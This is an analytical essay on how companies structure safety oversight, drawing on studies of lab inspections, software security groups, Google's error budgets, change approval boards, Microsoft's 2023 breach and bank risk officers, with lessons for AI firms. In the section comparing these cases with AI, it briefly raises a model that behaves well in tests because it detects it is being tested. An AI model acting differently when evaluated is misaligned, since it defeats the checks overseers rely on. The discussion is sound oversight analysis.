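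Some people can ignore even a precise finding without consequence. In *Rank Has Its Privileges*, Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey studied safety inspections of research laboratories at a large university, where inspectors reported their findings to the scientist in charge. One group of well-funded, high-status researchers with tenure kept breaking the rules anyway. The equivalent in a company would be the team whose product brings in most of the revenue. A safety group can do little about such a team unless the chief executive is willing to back the safety group.

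### Moving in with the product team

Placing safety staff in product teams remedies most of these failures. Embedded staff see a design early, know which test results are missing, and can tell whether a team follows a standard or only files the paperwork.

Safety staff who share in a team's everyday work may also get more cooperation. *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) compared two groups of professionals who oversaw compliance in the same university laboratories. One group did the dull everyday chores itself, and its members gained enough authority that researchers complied voluntarily. The other handed the chores to outsiders and met researchers mostly at annual inspections and training sessions. Researchers complained about it to management, and it eventually lost its responsibilities. The study covers only two groups at one university, but the second group failed in the way that critics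 of remote safety groups predict.

Overseers who work closely with the people they oversee risk capture, meaning they start to serve those people's interests. After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) quotes one anonymous supervisor from Beim's report, whose impression was that capture set in "within three weeks on the job". The report also describes many supervisors as reluctant to press banks for changes. Some of those interviewed blamed a lack of seniority, training and confidence, which would be a problem however closely supervisors worked with the banks.

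Reviewers can report only the problems they notice, so a company may learn more from a reviewer embedded in a product team, even if loyalty to the team keeps that reviewer quiet about some problems. If a remote reviewer notices 20 per cent of serious problems and reports 95 per cent of those, the company hears about 19 per cent. If an embedded reviewer notices 80 per cent and reports only half of those, it hears about 40 per cent. The remote reviewer reports more only if the embedded one keeps quiet about more than about three-quarters of what they notice. Nobody has good figures for either kind of reviewer in a technology company, and this comparison leaves out the further harm that a reviewer loyal to the team does by assuring everyone that someone has checked.

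Rotation is one defence against inspectors losing their objectivity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978, and has worried about their objectivity from the start. NRC (2022) lists the precautions: inspectors must disclose earlier relationships with plant staff, the agency discourages them from socialising with plant employees, and none could stay at a plant for more than seven years. But an early report by Congress's auditors, GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, found that a plan to move inspectors at least every five years would cost each of them $7,700 on average, and that the agency had held back because it feared resignations. In September 2025, the commission raised the limit from seven years to ten because it was still having trouble filling the posts,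 according to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025).

A company could instead tie embedded staff more closely to the central group, but this may not help. Accountants who work inside a business unit have long had a similar double loyalty, to the unit and to head office, and Hartmann warns that their social ties with local managers may make them less independent. *Balancing the dual responsibilities of business unit controllers* (Maas and Matějka, 2009) reports a survey of 134 such accountants. Those whose jobs put more emphasis on their duty to head office had more conflicting and unclear roles, which in turn went with more misreporting of the unit's data. The survey cannot rule out that companies stress this duty most in units whose figures they already distrust.

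*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models a company that can use internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, or external auditors, who are expensive but honest. Harsher penalties for the manager also raise the bribe the manager is willing to offer. The best arrangement may include random external audits. In a technology company, the bribe would more likely be a good appraisal or an easy working life, and the central safety group could act as the external auditor.

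At the invented company, fully re-checking one randomly chosen release a week would occupy three of the central group's 20 people. If an embedded reviewer approved ten bad releases in a year, there would be about a 29 per cent chance that at least one would be re-checked. That might deter someone who stood to lose their job, but it would have much less effect on a reviewer who had sincerely come to believe that the product was safe.

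## Can a small group set standards and leave the fixes to product teams?

Many large companies already run software security this way. A small central team, usually called a software security group, writes the rules and checks whether product teams follow them. The product teams repair their own code. Google uses a similar division of labor to keep its online services running. People in both fields have had years to find the arrangement's weaknesses, and they deal mostly with failures they can count.

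### How a software security group works

The group's basic job is to write standards that engineers can apply without asking anyone. Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* recommends a "bug bar", which ranks security flaws by severity and sets the required response for each level. For example, teams might have a set number of days to fix every flaw rated critical or important. Microsoft advises companies never to relax the bar once they have set it.

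Standards work better when following them takes no effort. Suppose an attacker types a database command into a website's search box, and a carelessly written program runs it. The central group could tell all 2,000 engineers at the invented company to guard against this every time they write a search box. It could also give them a shared database tool that treats anything a user types as plain text, so that an engineer would have to bypass the tool to make the mistake. This kind of secure default avoids much of the conflict between safety work and launches, because the safe way is also the quickest. Companies seem to be moving in this direction. Black Duck (2026), a security firm that surveys company programmes every year, reports a rise of more than 40 per cent in firms setting up standardised technology stacks, meaning approved sets of tools for building software.

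Automated checks can catch mistakes that a default cannot prevent. The group writes a rule once, and a program applies it whenever an engineer submits code. This takes the group about as much work for 30 releases a week as for three, so a group too small to review every release by hand can still check them all for known mistakes.

The group also needs champions inside the product teams, like those in Microsoft's AI governance. In software security, champions are developers, testers or managers who spend part of their time on security. According to Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023), some companies ask for volunteers, some pick people who stood out in training, and others assign someone to every team and keep those who do the job well. Champions answer colleagues' questions and tell the central group when a rule is needlessly getting in the way.

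No company meets all its own standards all the time, and tightening a standard can put dozens of teams in breach of it at once. Under Microsoft's guidance, a team that cannot comply in time applies for a temporary exception. The team writes down why it needs the exception, what it will do meanwhile to reduce the risk, how it will comply and when the exception expires. Exceptions that carry more severe risks need approval from more senior managers. If the exception expires before the team has fixed the problem, it must apply again.

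In this arrangement the central group describes the risk, and a named executive signs to accept any flaw left unfixed. The executive cannot later claim not to have known about it. The group doesn't need a veto, so it is under less pressure to block everything that might embarrass it.

Signing exceptions can become a formality, though. If each of the invented company's 40 teams has three exceptions open at a time and each lasts 90 days, someone has to decide on nearly 490 requests a year, or about two every working day. An executive who gets that many will probably stop reading them before signing.

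### One flaw, from report to repair

Suppose a customer of the invented company finds that changing a number in a web address brings up another customer's invoice. The table shows who would normally be responsible for each step.

| Step | What happens | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The customer writes to the company's security address, and a specialist confirms the flaw | Central group |
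| Rating | The specialist rates it critical, which gives the team seven days to fix it | Central group |
| Diagnosis | The team's champion traces it to a missing permission check | Product team |
| Fix | An engineer adds the check, a colleague reviews the code and automated tests run | Product team |
| Exception, if the team needs more than seven days | An executive accepts the risk until a fixed date, or tells the team to drop other work | Named executive |
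| Retest | The specialist tries the same trick again | Central group |
| Prevention | The group looks for the flaw in the other 39 products and builds the permission check into a shared tool | Central group, with each team repairing its own code |

The central group might spend three days on this and the product team a week. Nobody in the central group has to understand the invoicing code, which largely removes the worry that a separate group knows too little. But this is true only because everyone agrees that customers should not see each other's invoices, and anyone can repeat the trick to check the fix.

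The last step justifies having a central group, because the invoicing team has no reason to search 39 other products for its own mistake, and the other teams have no reason to suspect that they made the same one.

### What the largest survey shows

The best-known evidence on these programmes is the Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM, which began in 2008 and which Black Duck now runs. Weir, Migues and colleagues report in *Infiltrating Security into Development* that BSIMM assessors interview about 20 people at each company, including members of the central group and staff whose work the rules affect. The assessors record which of a long list of security activities the company carries out. An assessment takes about a month of one consultant's time. This makes the data much better than data from questionnaires that companies fill in themselves.

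The sixteenth edition came out in February 2026 and covers 111 organisations with 223,700 developers. The 2023 edition has more detail on staffing. Its 130 firms had about 270,000 developers, 3,600 people in their security groups and 7,500 champions. The average firm had about 2,080 developers, 28 people in the group and 58 champions, or about one group member for every 75 developers and one champion for every 36. The invented company is somewhat understaffed by comparison, with 20 specialists and 40 named contacts for 2,000 engineers.

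Some of those 28 may not be based centrally. *Exploring the Shift*, an article on the same kind of programme, notes that a software security group can be a federation of people in head office, engineering and elsewhere. The figures are good evidence that a few specialists commonly serve many developers, but weaker evidence of how many specialists report outside the product teams.

A firm can score well with few specialists per developer. Firms in the lowest-scoring fifth averaged 3.8 group members for every 100 developers, nearly three times the ratio for the whole survey, probably because small firms need at least a couple of specialists however few developers they have. In absolute numbers, however, firms with more people in the central group and in engineering teams tended to score higher, according to the 2023 report.

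Having champions at all is also associated with a higher score. Black Duck's 2023 report says in one passage that more than 80 per cent of firms in the highest-scoring group had a champions programme, compared with 20 per cent in the lowest. Another passage gives the shares as 88 and 38 per cent. The gap is large either way. Firms in the top group carried out an average of 73.2 of the model's 126 activities, compared with 22.3 in the bottom group.

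*BSIMM trends and recommendations*, from Synopsys, the survey's previous publisher, credits running a champions programme with "a measurable impact", but the survey cannot show that. Older programmes tend both to have champions and to score higher, and the survey's own 2023 report says there is too little data to tell which is the cause and which the effect. A company whose chief executive cares about security will presumably pay for champions and for most of the other activities the survey counts. Running a champions programme is also one of those 126 activities, so a firm that starts one gains a point even if the champions do nothing.

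Following the same firms over time adds only a little evidence. Assessors had visited 49 of the 130 firms at least twice, on average 33.5 months apart. Between the first and second visits, the number with champions rose from 13 to 37, and the average score rose by 13.1 activities, or about 40 per cent. But the firms were also expanding their other activities during that time, and firms that pay for a second assessment are likely to be the ones making an effort.

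A more basic limit is that the score measures what a company does about security, not how often attackers get in. The survey also can't compare companies with and without a security group because, as Weir and colleagues explain, every participant must have one. They do cite research on outcomes by Kwon and Johnson, including a study of 2,386 healthcare organisations. Organisations that invested in security before an incident had fewer failures than those that invested after one. This supports doing security work early, whether a central group or product teams do it.

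A company with 40 product teams could get much better evidence of its own by giving champions to 20 teams chosen at random and comparing the number of serious flaws in the two groups' products over the following year.

### Standards that stop short of the code

Companies are better at writing requirements than at enforcing them. In Black Duck's summary of the fifteenth edition of the *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, 109 of 121 firms had security checkpoints in their development process. Only 72 enforced them and tracked exceptions, and 69 required someone to sign off on security before release.

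Part of this gap may be deliberate. The 2023 report describes groups that begin by collecting each project's test results and offering an opinion, without trying to stop anything. They enforce the checkpoint later, when most teams already know how to pass it. A company partway through this process looks the same in the survey as one that never meant to enforce anything. Still, the firms that assessors visited twice seem to have preferred persuasion. While 24 more of them took on champions, only four more started enforcing checkpoints.

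OWASP SAMM's *Benchmark Report*, from a non-profit project that publishes a rival model, reports the same weakness. Outside experts assessed 30 organisations, most of them global multinationals, and found that they defined security requirements but did not systematically address them in code. The sample is small and unusual, but these large companies have the most money to spend on getting this right.

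The fixes may also be falling behind. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) says that teams are creating flaws faster than they can repair them, despite small improvements in the share they fix. Veracode sells tools for finding flaws, so it has an interest in the subject. But the arrangement itself creates the problem, because a central group with a good scanner can find a thousand flaws in an afternoon and leave them all to product teams that are already busy.

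Teams may not change their habits even after an expert has shown them the problem. In *Can Security Become a Routine?*, Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017) followed a product group at a software company after outside consultants had attacked its product to find flaws and run a training workshop. The developers took the results seriously and worked on the flaws, but security did not become part of the group's routine. The group planned its work around new features, and its managers treated security as an aspect of quality that developers would look after on their own. This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of rewards predicts when managers can see features but not security.

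The study covers only one group, and the consultants were visitors with no power to set standards. A permanent central group with an enforced bug bar might have done better. But the case shows that the group's problem was not a lack of knowledge, so a central group that offers only training and test reports should expect product teams to make one round of repairs and then go back to working as before.

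### Error budgets

Google addressed the same difficulty in reliability by making failures limit a product team's releases, which the team cares about most. Site reliability engineers are software engineers who keep services running, and at Google they belong to a separate organisation from the developers who write those services. Left to themselves, developers would want to release constantly, and the people woken at night when something breaks would want them to stop.

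The two sides settle this in advance by agreeing on an availability target, which is never 100 per cent. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that extra reliability costs money for spare machines and takes engineers away from building features, so choosing how much failure to tolerate matters as much as preventing it. A target of 99.9 per cent allows a service to be down for 0.1 per cent of the time, or 43.2 minutes in 30 days. That allowance is called the error budget. At 99.99 per cent, it would be 4.32 minutes.

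Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) sets out how this might work for an online game. The policy counts failed requests instead of minutes. If the service gets a million requests in four weeks and the target is 99.9 per cent, it has a budget of 1,000 errors. While the service stays within budget, releases go ahead under the normal release policy. Once it exceeds the budget, all changes except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent bugs stop until the service is back within its target.

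Under the policy, what the developers must do also depends on what used up the budget. If it was their own bug, they must work on reliability. If it was a company-wide network problem, or a problem caused by another team that has already frozen its own releases, they may keep building features, although the freeze still applies. If a single incident uses more than 20 per cent of the budget (200 errors in this case), the team must write an account of what went wrong and give at least one fix top priority. If the two sides disagree about the calculations, the chief technology officer decides.

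So the reliability engineers hold something like a veto over releases, but when it applies depends on a number that both sides can see, not on their judgment. A developer who wants to release more has a direct reason to break less, which a fixed salary or a lecture about quality would not provide. Thurgood says the aim is not to punish anyone, and that about 70 per cent of outages come from changes, so stopping changes also removes the largest source of outages.

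Google's reliability engineers can also hand work back to product teams. Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who founded the group, writes in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) that Google caps the time they spend on operations, such as answering alarms and handling tickets, at 50 per cent. They spend the rest on engineering that reduces the attention the service needs. When operations work exceeds the cap, they pass the excess to the product team by reassigning tickets to its managers or putting its developers on call. For example, eight reliability engineers working 40 hours a week can spend at most 160 hours on operations. If the service needs 200, the product team's developers have to cover the other 40, which takes the equivalent of one developer away from writing features.

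Leaving the fixes to product teams gives them a reason to keep checking their work rather than rely on somebody else to catch their mistakes, because they have to fix whatever they miss, even in the middle of the night.

Google relaxes the rule when enforcing it would delay development too much. A single bad day can use up a whole month's budget, which would stop releases for a month, and Google Cloud (2018) says that "in practice, this may not be acceptable". It suggests slowing releases drastically instead, so that engineers have time to fix the causes. In another of its examples, one outage uses 70 per cent of a 30-day budget (about 30 minutes for a 99.9 per cent target), and background errors take the service over the limit. Releases continue if the reliability engineers judge that kind of failure rare enough or well enough dealt with. Google Cloud says this is deliberate, because the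 policy favours development speed.

That may well be sensible for a shopping site. It also replaces the automatic rule with a judgement just when the failure is large, and a determined product manager can argue with that judgement.

### Does outside approval prevent failures?

If standards and budgets leave gaps, a company might want somebody outside the product team to approve each change. Many companies have used change advisory boards for this for decades. A board typically meets every week or two, reads a form describing each proposed software change, and approves or rejects it.

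DORA, a research programme at Google, reports in *Streamlining change approval* that its 2019 research linked approval by an outside board or a senior manager to slower delivery. The research found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quantifies the link with slower delivery, reporting that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

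DORA's explanation is that slow approval makes teams save up their changes and release them in large batches. A release with 50 changes is more likely to fail than a release with one, and the cause is harder to trace. The delay therefore adds risk, and a company that responds to failures by adding another layer of approval makes the next batch even larger.

The findings are also correlations, since they come from surveys in which people who work with software describe their own organisations. DORA observes that companies that have had a lot of failures tend to add approvals. That would make approvals look useless or harmful even if they helped. The figure of 2.6 also needs care because delivery performance is partly a measure of speed, so a board that took two weeks over each change would lower a company's ranking even if it prevented every failure. The absence of any link with failed changes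 is more telling, but a failure rate counts a misplaced button and a ruined database as one failure each, and a board might be good at stopping only the second kind.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed how financial firms managed changes to their systems in 2019 in *Implementing Technology Change* (2021). Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that 1.6 per cent of all changes caused an incident, which came to more than 13,700 incidents and implies about 860,000 changes. The rate for major changes was 3.8 per cent. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), boards had approved over 90 per cent of the major changes the FCA examined, and some had not rejected any, so the FCA questioned how effective the boards were.

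On its own, an approval rate above 90 per cent is weak evidence that a board approves changes without scrutiny, though a board that has never rejected anything is harder to defend. If about one major change in 25 will cause trouble, a board with perfect foresight would approve the other 24. A board can also do good before it meets, if engineers prepare more carefully because they know someone will read the form. To judge these boards, one would need to know whether the few changes they rejected were the bad ones.

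But the same FCA review also found that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes. Forrester's *The New Change Management*, based on a consultancy's own research, reports a similar combination of results. Effective change management was strongly associated with better availability, but sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, was not associated with any benefit.

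These results are compatible. Control seems to help, but not when it means making a distant committee read every form. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change when the engineer submits it, that automated tests run at the same time, and that the company build security controls into its shared platform. The process should flag high-risk changes early for closer scrutiny. The board would stop approving individual changes and focus on coordination and large decisions, such as whether to accept a business risk to launch sooner.

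For the invented company, this means letting product teams approve most of its 30 weekly releases under rules the central group has written. DORA's findings are much weaker evidence about the occasional new AI model, because the data come from ordinary software, where a team can keep a change small and reverse it within minutes if it goes wrong.

### Microsoft moves security into its divisions

Microsoft had central standards, good tools and one of the oldest secure development programmes in the industry, but in 2023 hackers linked to China still got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in 2024.

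The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, which let them forge the digital passes that let users into their accounts. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after the work caused a large outage, and it had no automatic warning that an old key was still in use. Under Microsoft's own guidance on exceptions, this was a departure from good practice with no expiry date and no plan for returning to it. The decision also put reliability ahead of security, since customers notice an outage within minutes but may not notice a security failure for years.

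The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It recommended that the chief executive and directors take charge of changing that culture, and that they consider holding back new features until security had improved.

In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it would place deputy chief information security officers in its product divisions. The deputies work under the company's chief information security officer and share responsibility for managing risk with the engineering teams. Microsoft also tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on security. The new structure is hub-and-spoke, but the deputies are much more senior than security champions, who are engineers doing security work for a few hours a week. A deputy can speak directly to the person who runs the division.

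Microsoft said in its April 2025 progress report that its 14 deputies had each completed an inventory of the risks in their area. It described five of the programme's 28 objectives as nearly complete and 11 as having made significant progress. These figures are the company's own and measure work done, not break-ins prevented. The board could not return to check them, because the US government had dismissed its members in January 2025. In July 2025, attackers broke into organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first repair for the flaws turned out to be incomplete. This was a single incident, in a version that customers run on their own machines, so it is not enough evidence to judge the reorganisation.

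If the reorganisation did work, it would also be hard to tell which part was responsible, because Microsoft made three changes at about the same time. It moved security staff closer to the products, gave them a direct line to top management and changed what executives are paid for. Under incentive theory, the change in pay would account for most of the effect.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

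Some AI failures are similar enough to outages that the same methods work. For the chatbot that sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, a standard might allow one dangerous answer in 10,000. If users ask a million questions about medicines in four weeks, the product team has a budget of 100 dangerous answers. If it exceeds that budget, new releases stop until it has dealt with the problem.

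Dangerous answers are harder to detect than outages because they look much like safe ones until somebody checks them. Suppose the permitted rate is one dangerous answer in 10,000. A chatbot giving them at twice that rate would still have about a 14 per cent chance of passing a random check of 10,000 answers with no dangerous ones found. The central group would have to pay for far more checking than a reliability engineer does, and would still be less sure of the result.

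The method fails for catastrophes. Suppose one team's model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year and another's has a 10 per cent chance. After five years, the first team has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record and the second has a 59 per cent chance. Nobody could tell the teams apart by their results in time to act. Stopping releases once the budget is spent does not help either, because the first failure is the one the company needed to prevent.

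Security has rare disasters too, such as the theft of Microsoft's signing key, but it also has a steady supply of smaller attacks to learn from. Weir and colleagues cite a model by Barth and others in which a defender who mostly reacts to attacks, and learns from each one, can do about as well as a defender who tries to prevent them all. A company trying to prevent the first disaster of its kind has no such record of attacks and has to rely on substitutes, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

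That makes the choice of test much more important, and AI companies have not agreed on one. Any competent engineer can repeat the invoice trick and see whether it still works, but a worrying test result from an AI model is open to dispute. The product team can argue that the standard is wrong, and sometimes the team will be right. A central group at an AI company therefore needs its own researchers and has to revise its standards far more often than Microsoft's advice never to relax a bug bar implies.

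The fixes also differ. The engineer who repaired the invoice page knew how to write a permission check, but if a model behaves well in tests because it detects that it is being tested, the product team, like everyone else, may have no reliable way to correct it. A standard that requires the team to remove the behaviour then amounts to a ban on the release, which gives the group that wrote it a veto even if the company did not intend to give it one.

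## Do banks with stronger independent risk functions take fewer bad risks?

Many banks give a separate department that kind of veto. A loan officer in a branch finds customers and earns more by lending more. A risk manager in another department, on a fixed salary, can refuse the riskier loans. Within a few years the bank knows which borrowers have stopped paying, so economists can check whether the veto reduced defaults. Banking is therefore the best source of data on whether separating risk control from sales helps.

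### A second decision on risky mortgages

In *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, Berg (2015) studied about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank. A loan officer entered the applicant's income and debts, the home's value and the size of the loan. The bank's software then rated the applicant from 1 (safest) to 12 (riskiest) and calculated the loan as a share of the home's value. The loan officer could approve the safer combinations of rating and loan share alone. The software rejected the worst, fewer than 1 per cent of applications. About 11 per cent fell in between and went to a risk manager, who made the final decision.

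The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They read the documents, questioned the loan officer by phone or email, and usually decided within a day or two. In one case, a couple aged 45 with two car loans and no down payment wanted to buy an old house. The risk manager refused, partly because nobody had allowed for the cost of repairs. A younger couple, also with no down payment and both on fixed-term contracts, asked for €500,000. The risk manager requested their CVs, saw top grades from leading universities, and approved the loan.

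The bank sent its riskier applications for review, so comparing reviewed loans with the others doesn't show whether the reviews worked. Within two years, 3.18 per cent of the reviewed loans defaulted, against 2.81 per cent of the others. To separate the effect of review from the riskiness of the applications, Berg used a change in the rules. Until April 2009, only loans larger than the value of the home needed a risk manager's approval. From May 2009, some smaller loans to applicants with ratings of 6 to 8 also needed it. The table shows two-year default rates for loans of 90 to 100 per cent of the home's value.

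| Applicant's rating | Applied before May 2009 | Applied from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (no review in either period) | 9.36% | 4.36% |
| 6 (review from May 2009) | 14.15% | 2.54% |

Defaults fell in both rows, probably because the economy was recovering. Among applicants rated 5, they fell by about half. If review made no difference, defaults among those rated 6 should also have fallen by about half, to roughly 6.6 per cent. Instead they fell to 2.54 per cent, about 60 per cent lower than that. Berg made the same kind of comparison, known as difference-in-differences, for all the loans the new rule affected. After allowing for differences between borrowers, Berg again found a cut of about 60 per cent, this time in the odds of default.

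Berg also used a second method, called regression discontinuity, to compare applicants on either side of the line after the rule changed. Those rated 6 should be slightly riskier than those rated 5, yet they now defaulted less often. The bank's staff told Berg that they used the line only to decide who needed a review, not for other purposes such as setting interest rates. Berg estimated with this method that review cut defaults at the line by about two-thirds.

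Loan officers could have distorted this comparison by adjusting an applicant's figures to avoid a review. The bank's system kept the figures officers first entered, so Berg repeated the estimate using those. The effect shrank only from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9, although it became less certain.

The risk managers might still have been too cautious, because a reviewer who is blamed for bad approvals but not for needless refusals has reason to refuse too often. The bank guarded against this with an unwritten understanding that they would accept a certain share of applications, and they accepted about 80 per cent. Suppose 100 people apply and five of them would default. If the risk manager refuses 20 and halves the default rate among the other 80, from 5 to 2.5 per cent, two of them default. The 20 refusals caught three bad loans and turned away 17 people who would have repaid.

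The bank earned a margin of only about 1 per cent a year on its loans, which would not have covered the losses from making all 20 loans. Three defaults in 20 over two years is 7.5 per cent a year. The bank expected to recover about 69 per cent of the money if loans like these defaulted, so it would have lost about 2.3 per cent a year to defaults. Berg also concluded that the refused loans would very probably have lost money.

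Berg's explanation is the advocates model, in which two people with opposite incentives argue a case better than one person who has to weigh both sides. Risk managers' greater experience does not seem to be the reason, because review helped as much with experienced loan officers as with new ones. In a 2014 talk, Berg compared risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argues against candidates for sainthood. The devil's advocate knows no more than anyone else and rarely stops a candidate, but people prepare their cases more carefully because someone will attack them. If risk managers had the same effect, some of the improvement came from loan officers who stopped submitting hopeless applications.

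However, Berg compared loans that a risk manager reviewed with loans that nobody reviewed. A second loan officer in the same department might also have noticed that the old house needed repairs. The study is therefore strong evidence for requiring a second decision on risky cases, but weaker evidence that the second person must work in a different department. It does counter the objection that remote reviewers know too little to be useful, at least where the important facts can be recorded in a file.

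### Scoring the risk function of a whole bank

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored the risk functions of 72 large US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78 per cent of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007. They looked at entire companies because a bank can check its mortgages carefully and still ruin itself by trading securities.

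The score combines six facts, mostly from the companies' public filings. Four of them concern the chief risk officer:

- whether the company has one, or someone else who does that job
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether that person is among the five highest-paid executives
- how that person's pay compares with the chief executive's

The other two are whether any independent director on the board committee that oversees risk has worked in banking or finance, and whether that committee meets more often than the average for such committees.

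The score mainly measures status. A risk chief who earns nearly as much as the chief executive is presumably harder to ignore, but the score does not show whether the risk chief ever stopped a trade. Some pay figures are also estimates, because companies disclose pay only for their five highest earners. Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that a risk chief outside that group earned slightly less than the fifth-highest earner.

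Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a company's shares on its worst 5 per cent of trading days, or about 12 days a year. From 1995 to 2010, this fall averaged 4.7 per cent. A company whose score was one standard deviation higher would have lost between 4.1 and 4.4 per cent instead, depending on the method. The gains in profit during the crisis were proportionally much larger, but Ellul and Yerramilli warn against applying the crisis figures to normal years.

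It is less clear how the high scorers avoided trouble. At first they seemed to have held fewer of the riskier mortgage-backed securities that set off the crisis. That link disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli better accounted for the very largest banks holding far more of these securities than the rest.

A cautious bank may also appoint a powerful risk chief and stay out of risky business, in which case the risk chief could be a sign of the bank's caution without adding to it. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this in how banks behaved after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. Banks whose shares had the worst days that year had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and did not strengthen them any faster than other banks did. These banks seem to have had a settled way of doing business that a bad year did not change.

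Ellul and Yerramilli then compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the influence of any lasting culture. When a bank's score rose, its tail risk tended to be lower the following year, and the link was stronger than in the comparison between banks. But a bank that became more cautious could have promoted its risk chief and sold its riskiest holdings at the same time, without the first causing the second. Further tests suggested that such shifts in caution could not explain the whole result. They think that both explanations matter in practice and are very hard to separate.

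They also cite research by Keys and others on mortgage lenders, which used a similar measure of power. Fewer of a lender's mortgages defaulted when its risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' pay.

### Who the risk chief reports to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, asked whether it matters whom a bank's chief risk officer reports to. They expected chief executives to care most about growth, and risk officers who report to them to lose arguments about it. Using records from 2006, they looked at how US banks' shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008.

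Among 372 banks, having a risk chief on the executive board made no significant difference to share returns. However, the risk chief's reporting line did make a difference among the 85 mostly larger banks for which details were available. Compared with otherwise similar banks, returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the risk chief reported directly to the board of directors and about 28 points lower where the risk chief reported to the chief executive. Return on equity, a measure of profit, followed the same pattern.

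These effects are very large for a difference in reporting line. The average bank in this group lost 26 per cent of its share value, so the estimates imply a loss of roughly 2 per cent with one reporting line and 54 per cent with the other. They also rest on very few banks. Of the 85, only seven had a risk chief who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven had lost 70 per cent instead of 20, the average loss among the seven would have been about seven percentage points higher.

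In one version of their score, Ellul and Yerramilli added a seventh item for whether the risk function reported to the board, and got similar results. A direct line to the board may well help, but the case for it in technology companies should not depend heavily on evidence from seven banks.

Aebi and colleagues found that banks with a risk committee on the board did worse in the crisis than banks without one, unless the committee met often. Taken at face value, their estimates imply that a committee had to meet about seven times a year to be better than no committee, while the average was about four.

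They also suggest why a bank might not want a strong risk chief. Banks made extremely high profits before 2007, and a risk chief who held one bank back would have made it look worse than its competitors. Aebi and colleagues accept that better control may cost a bank some profit in normal years. Shareholders can see the lost profit every quarter, but the benefit may take a decade to appear.

### When the law orders a bank to have one

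After the crisis, the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Laws like this help researchers because incautious banks have to adopt the same structure as cautious ones. If the structure itself reduces risk, it should do so at both.

*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues) used the same two methods as Berg and found no evidence that either requirement changed how much risk banks took. An earlier version of the study (2019) found strong evidence that risk fell after the law was passed. A researcher who looked only at banks that had just appointed a risk chief could easily have credited the appointment with a fall that was happening anyway. According to a summary from Drexel LeBow, the business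 school of one of the researchers, banks also paid more attention to risk in these years, but this too was unrelated to the two requirements.

The evidence is weaker for risk chiefs than for committees. Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2023) could not use the regression discontinuity method on risk chiefs because too few banks had assets close to $50 billion. Finding no evidence of an effect in a small group of banks does not rule out a modest one. A bank that trusts its new controls may also take more risk, which would hide any improvement in how well it chooses its risks.

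Another study, *Risk governance*, is more encouraging. It reports that US bank holding companies whose boards, after regulators intervened, adopted practices for deciding how much risk to accept improved their headline performance significantly. This is an association, and as with the score, the reason may be that better-run banks are quicker to adopt such practices.

The Dodd-Frank result seems to contradict Berg's, perhaps because the two studies concern different powers. Under the mortgage rule, a specific person had to approve an individual loan before it could go ahead. The Dodd-Frank Act required banks to fill a post and form a committee, which a reluctant bank could do without giving either the power to stop anything. Meyer and Rowan's theory of organisations that adopt structures for appearances would predict much the same. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested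 it directly by giving some risk chiefs a veto and others only a title.

### Risk functions that could not say no

By 2008, every company in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, so having one did not guarantee that a company would avoid disaster. Two official inquiries describe how a bank can have a central risk function that gives it little protection.

*Changing Banking for Good*, published in 2013 by the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, was scathing about the three lines model, which divides risk work between the business, an independent risk function and internal audit. The commission, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, said the model had given banks a false sense of security and made it hard to tell who was at fault when something went wrong. It also said that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people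 bringing in the money, and that much of their work had become box-ticking.

HBOS, a British bank that had to be rescued in 2008, was an extreme case. The commission's separate report on it, *An accident waiting to happen*, found that the central risk function had low status compared with the lending divisions. The people who ran it had little experience of managing risk and expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank. A risk director in that position has a strong reason not to antagonise colleagues in other divisions, even if the role is formally independent.

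The commission wanted named senior managers to be personally responsible for what happened in their areas, and stronger protection for the independence of risk chiefs. It did not want banks to hand risk control back to the people who sell loans. Its evidence came largely from banks that had failed or behaved badly. These cases show that the three lines model achieves little when the second line has no power. They cannot show that the model made things worse, because banks that came through the crisis used it too.

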